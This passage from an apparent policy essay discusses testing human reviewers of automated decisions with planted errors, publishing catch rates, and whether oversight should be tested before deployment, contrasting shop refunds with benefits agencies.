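| Results | How many planted errors the reviewers corrected, and how many correct outputs they spoiled |

The last row is the most important, because a reviewer can have full authority, ten minutes and the whole file and still accept a plausible mistake. A small test can be enough to check this. If reviewers correct 35 of 50 planted errors, their true catch rate is probably between 56% and 81%. That estimate is precise enough to identify a team that approves everything, but not to compare two good teams. The planted errors have to resemble the software's real ones, since a team that spots a misspelled name may still overlook a missing exception in a contract.

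None of the laws described above sets a minimum catch rate, and a single figure would be hard to justify for refunds, loans and medical devices alike. A regulator could instead require organisations to publish their catch rates and explain why their review is adequate given the harm a missed error could cause. Organisations might plant easy errors to raise their catch rates, so the regulator or an independent auditor should choose the errors.

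This reply concedes much of Green's argument. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that its planned oversight works. The public could then review and reject the plan before the agency adopted it. He doesn't propose removing people and leaving the software in charge. The remaining disagreement is largely about timing, because an audit after launch can't show whether reviewers can prevent errors until some people have suffered them.

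A shop that wants to automate small refunds can tolerate waiting for the audit if it can find the customers it wrongly refused and pay them. The case for testing the reviewers first is much stronger for a benefits agency, because someone whose benefit is wrongly stopped can lose their home before the audit takes place. The agency could test the reviewers without affecting anyone by giving them old cases with known answers and the time they would have on an ordinary working day.
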